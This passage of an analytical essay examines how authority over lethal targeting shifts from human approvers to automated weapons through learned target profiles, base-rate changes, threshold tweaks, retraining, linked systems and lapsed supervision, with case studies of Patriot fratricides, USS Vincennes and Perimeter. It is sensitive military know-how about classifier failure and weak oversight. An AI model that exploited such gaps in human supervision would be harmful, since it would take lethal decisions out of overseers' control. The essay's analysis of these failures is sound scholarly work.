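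Precise rules have a drawback too, because they cover some cases they should leave out and miss others they should cover. A list of radars might include a model that a neutral airport also uses and omit one that the enemy bought last month. But an officer can read the list, see that it includes the airport's radar, and move the search area away from the airport.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, Schraagen points out that a guided missile and a loitering weapon both attack only what meets parameters that people have set. He argues that a system's autonomy always has bounds. This usefully corrects the idea that a weapon chooses its own purposes, but it helps little in judging how much choice is left inside the bounds, which may contain a single radar or every vehicle in a district.

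### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari compares two weapons that find their own targets within a class but leave very different amounts of choice to the machine. Neither carries out the whole targeting process by itself. The weapon most often cited as doing so is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a United Nations panel said had a "fire, forget and find" capability when forces used it in Libya in 2020. Sari argues that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone developed and validated targets on board.

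By one account, the Harpy can circle over its search area for up to two and a half hours. When it detects a radar signal that matches its library, it dives on the emitter. If the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Its operators do not need to know whether there is a radar in the area or where it is.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. It carries a camera and software trained to recognize types of target. In normal use, the crew chooses the type and assigns each bomb a particular target, so people make the selection. Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company has also mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade.

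Sari therefore imagines a weapon of this sort with more freedom. Its users send it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. It detects objects, classifies them, ranks those that qualify, divides the attack among them, and tracks each chosen target until it strikes. The division of work in the two cases looks like this:

| | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
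|---|---|---|
| People fix before launch | That hostile air-defence radars are targets; the library of signatures; how certain a match must be; the search area | Which classes are targets; the profile for each class; how certain a match must be; the criteria for ranking; the search area |
| The machine settles after launch | Which signals it detects; whether a signal matches the library; whether to attack that emitter | Which objects it detects; which class, if any, each belongs to; which candidates rank highest; how to divide the attack among them; whether it is still tracking the same object; whether to strike |

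Ranking targets leaves more choice to the weapon, even though people set the criteria. Suppose they program it to prefer air-defence systems to guns and then to choose the nearest target. It finds only two guns, one in an open field and one beside a farmhouse, and attacks the one beside the farmhouse because it is 200 metres closer. Its users chose "nearest" to save time and fuel, and probably never considered that this criterion could also determine whether the explosion was next to someone's house.

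The larger difference is in what the two weapons measure. As Sari puts it, the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the class. Radars emit radar signals by definition, so a weapon that detects the signal has detected what its users were looking for. The Harpy also attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of which object is which.

The radar signature that the Harpy matches shows what model of radar is transmitting, but whether the radar is hostile depends on who operates it. If both sides in a war bought the same model, the signal alone may not be enough to distinguish them, and a decoy that copies the signal will also match. So even the Harpy detects only part of what its users mean by "hostile radar". But they can easily see which part is missing, and can ask before launch whether anyone else in the area has that radar.

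### Learned stand-ins

With learned features, it is much harder to see what is missing. The users of the second weapon want it to attack enemy artillery. Its camera records patterns of light, and during training the software found patterns that usually went with the label "self-propelled gun". These might include a long barrel and tracks, but also bare earth if most of the training pictures came from firing ranges. Sari describes such features as proxies for the ones that matter in law, and says that the weapon's reliability depends on how closely they match the legal category. He counts building target profiles among the human choices. With a learned profile, people choose the examples and labels but have less control over what the software learns from them.

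Article 36 represents the problem as two overlapping circles, one for everything that fits the target profile and one for everything the users intend to attack. Anyone can work out that an anti-vehicle mine's profile also fits other heavy things. Users of a weapon that detects engine heat can expect it to react to buses and tractors. Nobody can draw up such a list for a learned profile. Testers can count the software's mistakes on thousands of pictures, but this gives them an error rate for similar pictures and does not show what else would set the software off.

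Even a weapon that recognised guns perfectly could select some that the officer did not mean to include. A burnt-out gun, a gun outside a museum and a gun whose crew is surrendering all have the right shape. An officer who approves "self-propelled guns" probably means guns that somebody can still fire. Unless the profile includes signs of that, such as a warm engine or recent movement, the weapon applies a broader rule than the officer intended. In Sari's view, the distinction between applying a rule and making one becomes even less clear if the weapon also adjusts its own profiles or thresholds as it learns.

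### Putting a number on what is left open

A measure from information theory can illustrate how much a rule leaves open. It is the uncertainty about the target that remains given everything the approver knows, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For N equally likely targets, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. In general, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all targets, where p is the probability of each target.

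A missile fired at one known radar leaves the machine 0 bits of choice. A Harpy sent to an area with eight equally likely radars leaves 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, would identify the one it attacks. A weapon that might attack any of a thousand equally likely vehicles leaves about 10 bits. A salvo of three weapons that might hit any three of twenty vehicles also leaves about 10 bits, since there are 1,140 possible combinations.

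The figure depends on the approver as well as the weapon. Suppose only one of the eight radars transmits on most nights, so the officer gives it a 90% chance of being the target and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other seven. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 0.75, although the Harpy and its library are unchanged. If the officer instead shrank the search area to include only four equally likely radars, the uncertainty would be 2 bits.

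But a rule can leave the outcome uncertain without giving the machine a choice. A weapon that tosses a coin to decide between two tanks leaves 1 bit of uncertainty but exercises no judgement. An artillery shell may land anywhere within a hundred metres of its aim point, but it doesn't choose where. With the Harpy, much of the uncertainty comes from the enemy, who decides which radars to switch on.

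One way to estimate the machine's share of the choice more closely is to ask how unsure the approver would still be about its targets if they could see the whole scene. Given the Harpy's library and a record of every signal in the area, an approver could usually predict which emitters it would attack if it came across them. Someone looking at twenty vehicles through the other weapon's camera might still not know which ones the software would classify as guns. By this test, the learned rule leaves more of the choice to the machine, even if both weapons started with the same number of possible targets.

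A predictable rule can also be a terrible choice. If a commander orders a weapon to destroy every vehicle now on a bridge, and can see that they are all buses, there is no uncertainty about what it will attack. The measure also doesn't account for how much the choice of target matters. Eight identical enemy radars leave 3 bits even if the commander does not mind which one the weapon hits, while a weapon with a 99% chance of hitting a tank and a 1% chance of hitting an ambulance leaves only 0.08 bits.

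Finally, the probabilities are the approver's own estimates and may be wrong. An officer who is sure that the only vehicle in the area is an enemy gun will calculate 0 bits, whatever is really there. Nobody can list everything that might match a learned profile, so the figure will probably be too low for the rules that approvers understand least.

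## How decision authority can shift after approval

An approver's estimates reflect conditions on the day of approval, but the rule may stay in force for years. Suppose a commander approves an automatic gun battery to protect a besieged port from drone boats, small unmanned craft that carry explosives. A classifier scores every approaching vessel, and the battery fires at any vessel the classifier flags. If the battery later sinks the wrong boat, there are three possible explanations, which people often confuse.

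The battery may have malfunctioned, for example if a corroded cable made it fire at a boat that the classifier had passed as harmless. Or there may be a misfit, where the rule works as written but defeats its author's purpose. For example, the classifier might flag a fishing boat because it is low and fast, and the battery would sink it even though the commander never wanted to sink fishing boats.

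Decision authority shifts when an approved rule determines the outcome of a case that the person who approved it never considered. Suppose a commander approves a rule under which a battery fires on any boat in certain waters that fits a target profile. Months later, a neutral navy starts sending unmanned boats through those waters to clear mines, and they fit the profile. Whether to fire on them is a political question that the commander has not considered, and the battery will fire unless someone considers it first.

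One way to tell a misfit from a shift is to imagine showing the commander the case beforehand. The commander would say at once that the battery should not fire on the fishing boat, but would have to think about the neutral navy's boats, or call the foreign ministry. Only the second case is a shift of authority in the strict sense. The commander still has formal authority over the battery and can switch it off, but no person decides whether to fire on those boats.

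### When circumstances change

Suppose the classifier has the same error rates as the launcher-spotting program in the motorway example: it flags 95% of drone boats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless vessels. At the time of approval the port is closed to trade, and 20% of contacts are hostile. A year later it reopens, fishing boats and grain ships return, and only 0.5% of contacts are hostile. For every 20,000 contacts, the results are:

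| | Port closed | Port open |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts | 4,000 | 100 |
| Harmless contacts | 16,000 | 19,900 |
| Hostile contacts flagged (95%) | 3,800 | 95 |
| Harmless contacts flagged (1%) | 160 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 96% | 32% |

The rule and its approval have not changed, but two in three alarms are now false, compared with one in 25 when the port was closed. The commander knew both error rates and that the port was closed. Somebody later reopened the port for trade, but nobody decided that the battery should fire mostly at harmless boats.

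The share of alarms that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of contacts that are hostile, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With these error rates, most alarms are wrong once fewer than about 1% of contacts are hostile. For 96% of alarms to be correct again in the open port, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about fiftyfold, from 1% to 0.02%.

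If only 32% of alarms were right, the commander would surely switch the battery off, so this case is a misfit. But traffic returns gradually, and when 4% of contacts are hostile, 80% of alarms are right. Whether that is good enough depends on how badly the port needs defending. The commander never considered that question, and the rule determines the answer for as long as the battery stays on.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect in real financial data. Their detector searched the price of a stock-index future for jumps that marked official economic announcements. On two sets of dates that mostly had announcements, an average of 95.5% of its detections were right. On a third set, in which only about one date in ten had an announcement, 18.3% were right. The researchers could count the mistakes because they had an independent list of announcements.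 Someone who has only the detector's output cannot tell which detections are false, and a gun crew that sinks boats at night several miles offshore may have nothing else to check against.

In the port, only the mix of vessels changed, and each type looked the same as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift. In a concept shift, objects look the same but their correct labels change, as when civilians start driving lorries that a retreating army abandoned.

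Changes in appearance can also alter error rates. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained a detector on simulated drone images of a city in clear weather. In those conditions, 75% of its detections were correct. In three sets of images with mixed bad weather, 50%, 35% and 16% were correct. Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather did better. Adding rules for discarding doubtful detections raised the lowest figure from 16% to 54%. The detector still found almost all the real objects it had found before, but those were only 14% of the objects present.

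The angle of view also matters. In 2021 a U.S. Air Force general described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

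A monitor that relies on a classifier's own outputs can therefore miss the decline. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that, when conditions shift, common methods of this kind overestimate how well radar detectors work. It proposes a better estimate that compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. However, that mix would also be out of date in the reopened port.

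Language models that give tactical advice have a similar weakness. Across the 136 scenarios of *WARBENCH* (2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality, but its score fell to 0.48 when 40% of the intelligence was contradictory.

Some approvals go out of date faster than others, depending on the target. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that warships and incoming missiles are military objectives by nature, so they will probably still be military objectives when the weapon detects them. A bridge may stop being a military objective when the enemy's supply convoys take another road.

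### One approval, many engagements

A rule can stay just as accurate while people use it far more often than the approver expected. Suppose a brigade commander approves interceptor drones that hunt enemy reconnaissance drones by themselves. The commander knows that the brigade gets ten interceptors a week and that about 4% of their attacks hit a civilian drone by mistake, which means one mistake every two or three weeks. Then a new factory opens, deliveries rise to 1,000 a week, and there are about 40 mistakes a week. The officials who decided to order the extra interceptors were buying equipment and had no reason to look at the commander's approval.

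If every mistake does the same harm, the approval is still as good as it was, because successes have grown in proportion to mistakes. But suppose the civilian drones belong to a neighbouring country. Its government may accept an apology for one drone but close the border after forty. Nobody had to consider that risk when there were ten interceptors a week, so authority has shifted even though the rule works as well as before.

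### Changing the threshold or the target class

Users can often adjust a rule after its approval. Suppose a drone boat gets through and damages a pier, and the battery's crew lowers the classifier's threshold. The classifier now flags 98% of drone boats instead of 95%, but it also flags 5% of harmless vessels instead of 1%. In the closed port, the share of flagged vessels that are drone boats falls from 96% to 83%. In the reopened port, it falls from 32% to 9%.

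The commander had seen test results only for the old threshold. This time the crew decided on the change, though they were probably thinking about the pier rather than the fishing boats. Authority moved from the commander to the crew, not to the machine. If the commander had approved a range of settings, the crew was using authority the commander gave them. Otherwise, they made a decision that was the commander's to make.

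Staff can also widen the target class, for instance from missile launchers to the lorries that supply them. The software then attacks lorries, or recommends attacking them, under an approval given for launchers.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, discusses a 2024 magazine report that an Israeli program called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a chosen threshold as a suspected militant. The report's factual basis is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration. If the report is right, whoever set the threshold largely determined how many people were proposed without picking any of them. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Washington Post reporting that the Israeli military also relaxed its limit on acceptable civilian casualties while software was speeding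 up the search for targets. Finding targets faster would have meant the relaxed limit affected more attacks.

Each of these adjustments may be small. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until after they have ceded their authority. Threshold changes should be among the easier changes to detect, since software can log every new setting and who entered it.

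### Updates and retraining

An update replaces the approved rule. Suppose the enemy brings in a new rocket launcher that an army's vehicle classifier misses, and engineers retrain the classifier to find it. The new version finds the launcher but also flags water tankers, which look similar from above. Nobody decided to add the tankers, and the test results the approver knew were for the old version.

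An engineer can add a condition for the new launcher to a hand-written rule without changing the other conditions, but retraining a model can change weights throughout it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that retraining uses the same mechanism as the original training and differs only in its goal and data. It would therefore be odd to require approval for a newly trained model but treat retraining as maintenance.

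American procurement rules might let officials pass a major change to a targeting model as an ordinary software update, according to Lugo and Davis (2026) in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They took two hypothetical programs, one for targeting and one for planning flights, through the Pentagon's process for acquiring software. The rules suited the flight-planning program but had no clear triggers for retraining the targeting model or authorising it again. Whether lawyers must review an updated weapon again is a separate question. Because the programs were hypothetical and one analyst did all the scoring, the study is evidence of a gap in the written rules, not of what officials do. At a minimum, officers should be able to see which version of a model produced an output, as *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends.

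Some AI systems change without being updated. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may remember earlier work. In one of its scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and hands it from one watch to the next, along with its own past inferences, which the new officer cannot tell from observations. What the agent has stored affects what it does next, but its version number stays the same, so nobody repeats the tests. Richard and colleagues inferred this problem from a review of 240 testing practices and did not run experiments.

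Weapons that learn from their own trial and error would shift authority further, because training and use would no longer be separate. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, does not see this as a reason to forbid them. She argues that such weapons might one day protect civilians better than people do, and that requiring a human to approve each attack could hinder this. If she is right, shifting authority to the machine could be an improvement, but the weapon would still be settling questions that its approver had not considered. An army cannot avoid the problem by refusing all updates, because the old classifier would keep missing the new launcher.

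### Linking separately approved systems

Suppose an army approves a program that flags suspicious radio signals. Most of the flags are wrong, but the approver accepts this because analysts check each one. Another officer approves a munition that flies to whatever coordinates it receives and attacks, assuming a person has checked them. A signals officer then connects the two systems to save four minutes, and the flags go to the munition unchecked.

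Both approvers were right about their own system, and both systems still perform as they did in testing. The signals officer decided to connect them, perhaps thinking of it as a networking job. But nobody decided that a flag was enough to justify an attack, and neither approver had any reason to consider that question. Flags that are right 32% of the time can be useful to an analyst, who discards the false ones, but they are far too unreliable to justify firing.

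Lavender's output reportedly also went into a second program, "Where's Daddy?" According to the account Wolf discusses, an operator added a proposed person to a target list after checking only that he was male. The second program then tracked him and alerted operators when he reached his home. Wolf explains that software can make mistakes both in classifying a person as a militant and in locating him. If each step were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, only 81% of attacks would be aimed at a real militant in the right place. Testing either program alone would not reveal this combined rate.

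Richard and colleagues expect shifts in decision authority to become harder to follow as armed forces connect AI agents. Ordinary programs exchange data in a format engineers specified in advance, but agents exchange whatever they generate at the time, and an error can gain authority from each agent that passes it on. When a country joins a coalition network, its system brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, and the list of connected systems that officials certified becomes out of date.

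### When supervision lapses

Some approvals depend on a human on the loop. Suppose a commander approves four drones to search for and attack enemy vehicles, on the condition that an operator checks each target on video and calls off doubtful attacks. Each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and a check takes one minute, so the operator has time to spare. With forty drones, the operator would have fifteen seconds per target. The enemy might also jam the video link, and the drones might carry on without it because a designer chose that setting years earlier.

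The commander expected the operator to handle cases such as a tank with its crew climbing out, and so never worked out what the drones should do in them. If the operator has no time to decide or no picture of the target, the target profile determines what the drones do. Several people contributed to this shift, including the staff officer who sent more drones, the designer and the enemy, but none of them decided that the drones should attack unsupervised.

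According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, armed forces want autonomous systems because of lost connections, high tempo and large numbers of machines. Supervision is therefore likely to fail in the same conditions that lead armed forces to buy these systems.

Human control can also lapse while the operator is still at the screen. Boulanin and colleagues report that people pay less attention to a machine the more reliable it seems, especially if they have other tasks. When something goes wrong, they often cannot understand the situation in time to act, which has contributed to fatal air-defence accidents. Richard and colleagues argue that a system effectively takes over the decision when people approve almost everything it recommends, but a high approval rate may only mean that the recommendations are good. Control depends on whether the operator would have noticed a bad one, and Richard and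 colleagues sensibly suggest recording every rejection and the reason for it.

### Are standing orders any different?

All of this can happen without software. For example, an officer might order sentries to shoot anyone who crosses a bridge at night, and then refugees might start using the bridge, or a new officer might extend the order to a second bridge. Soldiers have long obeyed outdated orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, held out in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander travelled there to relieve him of his orders from the Second World War. One could therefore reasonably object that an approved algorithm is one more standing order, and that armies know how to keep those up to date.

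Speed makes some difference when attacks follow one another faster than reports arrive. A sentry who shoots a refugee can see what has happened, and an officer may hear about it before the next night. Forty drones could finish their attacks before the first report arrives. But the approval of a slow weapon, such as a naval mine, also becomes outdated.

Generals have always given orders to thousands of soldiers, so the scale of drone forces is less new than it seems. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that soldiers may refuse unethical orders. A thousand extra drones enlarge an army without adding anyone who might refuse.

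Copies of a classifier make identical errors, which is a larger change. Suppose ten sentries each have a 1% chance of mistaking a certain fishing boat for a drone boat. If their mistakes are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten will make the same one, and those who recognise the boat can warn the others. Sentries' mistakes are not fully independent in practice, since they may have had the same bad briefing. But ten copies of a classifier that receive the same image will all flag the boat or all pass it. Engineers can correct every copy at once, which is much quicker than retraining soldiers, but only after somebody notices the error.

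This is why opacity probably matters most. An officer who takes over after the siege can read an order to guard the bridge "until the siege ends" and see that it has expired. Much the same is true of a hand-written rule for a gun, because the officer can read the minimum speed and ask whether any neutral boats now go that fast. The objection is therefore fairly convincing for hand-written rules. A learned rule has no conditions for the officer to read, so the officer must judge it by its results, which at the port would mean identifying wrecks. A sentry would also notice the refugees on the bridge, but the classifier only gives each fishing boat a score, which does not show that the port has reopened.

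## Rules set in advance in air defence and nuclear retaliation

Armed forces have used approved rules longest in air defence. The older systems use hand-written rules, which officers can at least read. Even so, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Several official inquiries produced an unusually detailed account of how people and an approved rule can together cause an attack that nobody wanted.

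### Aegis and Phalanx

Many American warships carry Aegis, a combat system that connects a radar to the ship's missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system designed to cover everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once.

Crews program Aegis with if-then rules called "doctrine statements". *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a U.S. Navy commander, lists the properties of a contact that these statements can refer to, including its position, height, course and speed, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and how it answers an IFF signal. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A crew might write that any air contact heading for the ship below 100 metres at more than 250 metres a second, with no IFF reply, is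 a hostile missile. Before a deployment, the operators find out which threats they are likely to meet and write statements to match. They should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region.

When a contact matches a doctrine statement, Aegis can work out how to hit it, choose a weapon and launch without any action by the crew, but the Navy does not normally allow this. Crews write a pause for human permission into the doctrine statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. Operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. They also did not trust the system enough to leave it on automatic, partly because turbulent air and coastlines can create false radar contacts and partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact.

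Hand-written rules can be hard to predict in combination, even when each one is easy to read. One rule might be to engage fast inbound contacts that give no IFF reply, and another to spare anything in a civil air corridor. To know what will happen to a fast inbound aircraft that gives no reply inside the corridor, an officer must also know which rule takes priority. With fifty rules, reading them all may not be enough to predict what the system will do.

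Montgomery nevertheless argues that relying on human permission is becoming more dangerous. In the paper's fictional opening, an American destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to wait for permission, and supersonic missiles hit the ship because its crew reacts too slowly. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a ship that detects one 25 kilometres away has about 25 seconds to respond. Crews have automatic modes because warning times can be this short, though the story is not evidence of how often a navy would lose ships this way.

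Phalanx defends a ship at close range, where there is even less time, so it runs the whole engagement by itself. When its search radar finds a contact, the computer checks the contact's speed and course. If the contact qualifies, a second radar tracks it, and the gun fires once the contact is in range. The radar also follows the bullets so the computer can correct the aim.

This use of automation is fairly uncontroversial. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, treats a rapid response to incoming missiles as a generally accepted necessity, and as teamwork between people and machines rather than a use of autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) classes Aegis and Patriot as human-supervised autonomous weapons. Both descriptions hold only if people can intervene in practice,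 and in 2003 the Patriot crews were poorly placed to do so.

### Patriot's automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator decides whether to fire each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system over more than 35 years, recounts the history of the automatic mode.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes, and there would have been little else at that altitude to hit. Patriot works much lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules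 handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched on the automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to manage each engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and kept using the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that warned of trouble, and recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's later investigation said the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley is hardly a neutral judge of that paper, but there were other warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier report (Hawley, 2007), describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training.

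### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both men aboard. The aircraft was the second of two returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, and it had begun its descent. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw it on their radar screen as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired.

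The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming down to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. An Aegis crew is supposed to make that kind of adjustment before it sails.

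There were two reasons for the missing IFF reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have sent an unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft were able to answer, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means a battery working on its own, not a computer acting without people.)

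The board also criticised the rules of engagement, the planned air routes and the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they practised responding to generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), U.S. Central Command instead blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement without negligence. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the attack. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises. Anyone who writes a rule that counts silence as a sign of hostility needs to allow for friendly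 aircraft with broken equipment, so the British criticism of the criteria seems more important.

A human was in the loop, since the crew chose to launch. They thought they were defending themselves against a missile because of a symbol that the computer had assigned under criteria someone else had written. Deveraux, like McFarland, argues that people control such weapons through what they decide beforehand. People had made all of those decisions in Kuwait, but the people who chose the criteria did not know about the Tornado, and the crew had learned to trust those criteria.

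### The U.S. Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. Hawley says that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone set a launcher to ready.

In early April, interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its seeker and detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

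The precaution had changed the effect of the order to make a launcher ready. In semi-automatic mode, someone still has to authorise the shot after that order, but in automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, making the launcher ready is the last human act before firing. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had followed their training.

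Accounts differ on what the computer classified. According to the Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report, Patriot mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the ballistic missile was a false track and the aircraft was merely nearby. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. If the later account is right, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved the pilot, because the computer had classified the false track rather than the aircraft.

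People also made the opposite mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes how an American F-16 pilot realised that a ground radar was tracking the plane, fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled a Patriot battery. The pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. No soldiers were hurt.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this effectively took the units out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

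The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already advised crews to operate Patriot manually. Hawley supported more operator control but doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. A general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British board wanted tighter criteria, which have the advantage that nobody has to apply them within that minute, but they might lead Patriot to ignore a real missile of an unexpected type.

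### The airliner shot down by USS Vincennes

Crews can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF reply. Crew members in the command centre took it for an Iranian fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain gave permission to fire.

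CNAS blames cognitive overload, since the commanders were dealing with several threats at once near a commercial air route. Later research on the incident found that people had mixed up radar track numbers, forgotten heights and speeds, and held on to their first assessment when new information contradicted it. The researchers also suggested improving the displays, so the way the ship presented its data may have been part of the problem.

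The Patriot crew had trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct readings. These cases make it hard to argue that a human decision at the last moment guarantees a better result. CNAS suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented the Vincennes attack. This is plausible, but an automatic firing mode would have spared the airliner only if someone had written suitable doctrine statements. A statement that required a descending path would have excluded the airliner. A statement covering any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings might have led to the same attack, even if everyone had read the data correctly.

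### Counting the failures

Two of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley gives as 18%. The Defense Science Board compares the nine real missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500, a much lower rate. Both figures are correct, but a commander could not use either to predict how often Patriot would hit a friendly aircraft in another war.

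The 18% depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2% if Patriot had engaged ninety missiles, and 100% if Iraq had fired none. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and it assumes that the engagements were independent and the conditions constant. Conditions weren't constant, because commanders changed the procedure after the first loss.

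A reliable failure rate would require records of everything that went right, and armed forces rarely publish those. Outsiders do not know how many hours ships have spent in automatic mode, or how often a system correctly held its fire. Public records of failures are also incomplete. Hawley heard stories of Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, but these are anecdotes. The error rate of the Aegis radar is secret, as is the full Defense Science Board report. Investigators are also much more likely to learn the truth when a missile hits an allied aircraft, whose wreckage and flight recorder they can examine, than when it hits the wrong target in enemy territory.

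The operational record also omits weapons that never entered service, so it leaves out some of the rules that officials trusted least. The Pentagon developed and tested the LOCAAS, a small munition that would have searched an area for missile launchers. According to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high.

These cases are good evidence of how an approved rule can fail and of weaknesses that training and testing had missed or left uncorrected, but poor evidence of how often such rules fail. Deveraux recommends that the Pentagon consider a formal database of mishaps like the one it keeps for aviation safety. The database would also have to record hours of operation without a mishap to produce a failure rate.

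### Perimeter

No country has ever had to use a rule for nuclear retaliation in combat. The best-known example of such a rule is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union first tested it in 1984. It was meant to allow retaliation even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders.

Russia's missile forces normally depend on a large staffed network, with almost 6,000 officers on duty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Perimeter is meant for use if an attack cuts that network off from the leadership. Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, whose sources included Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system.

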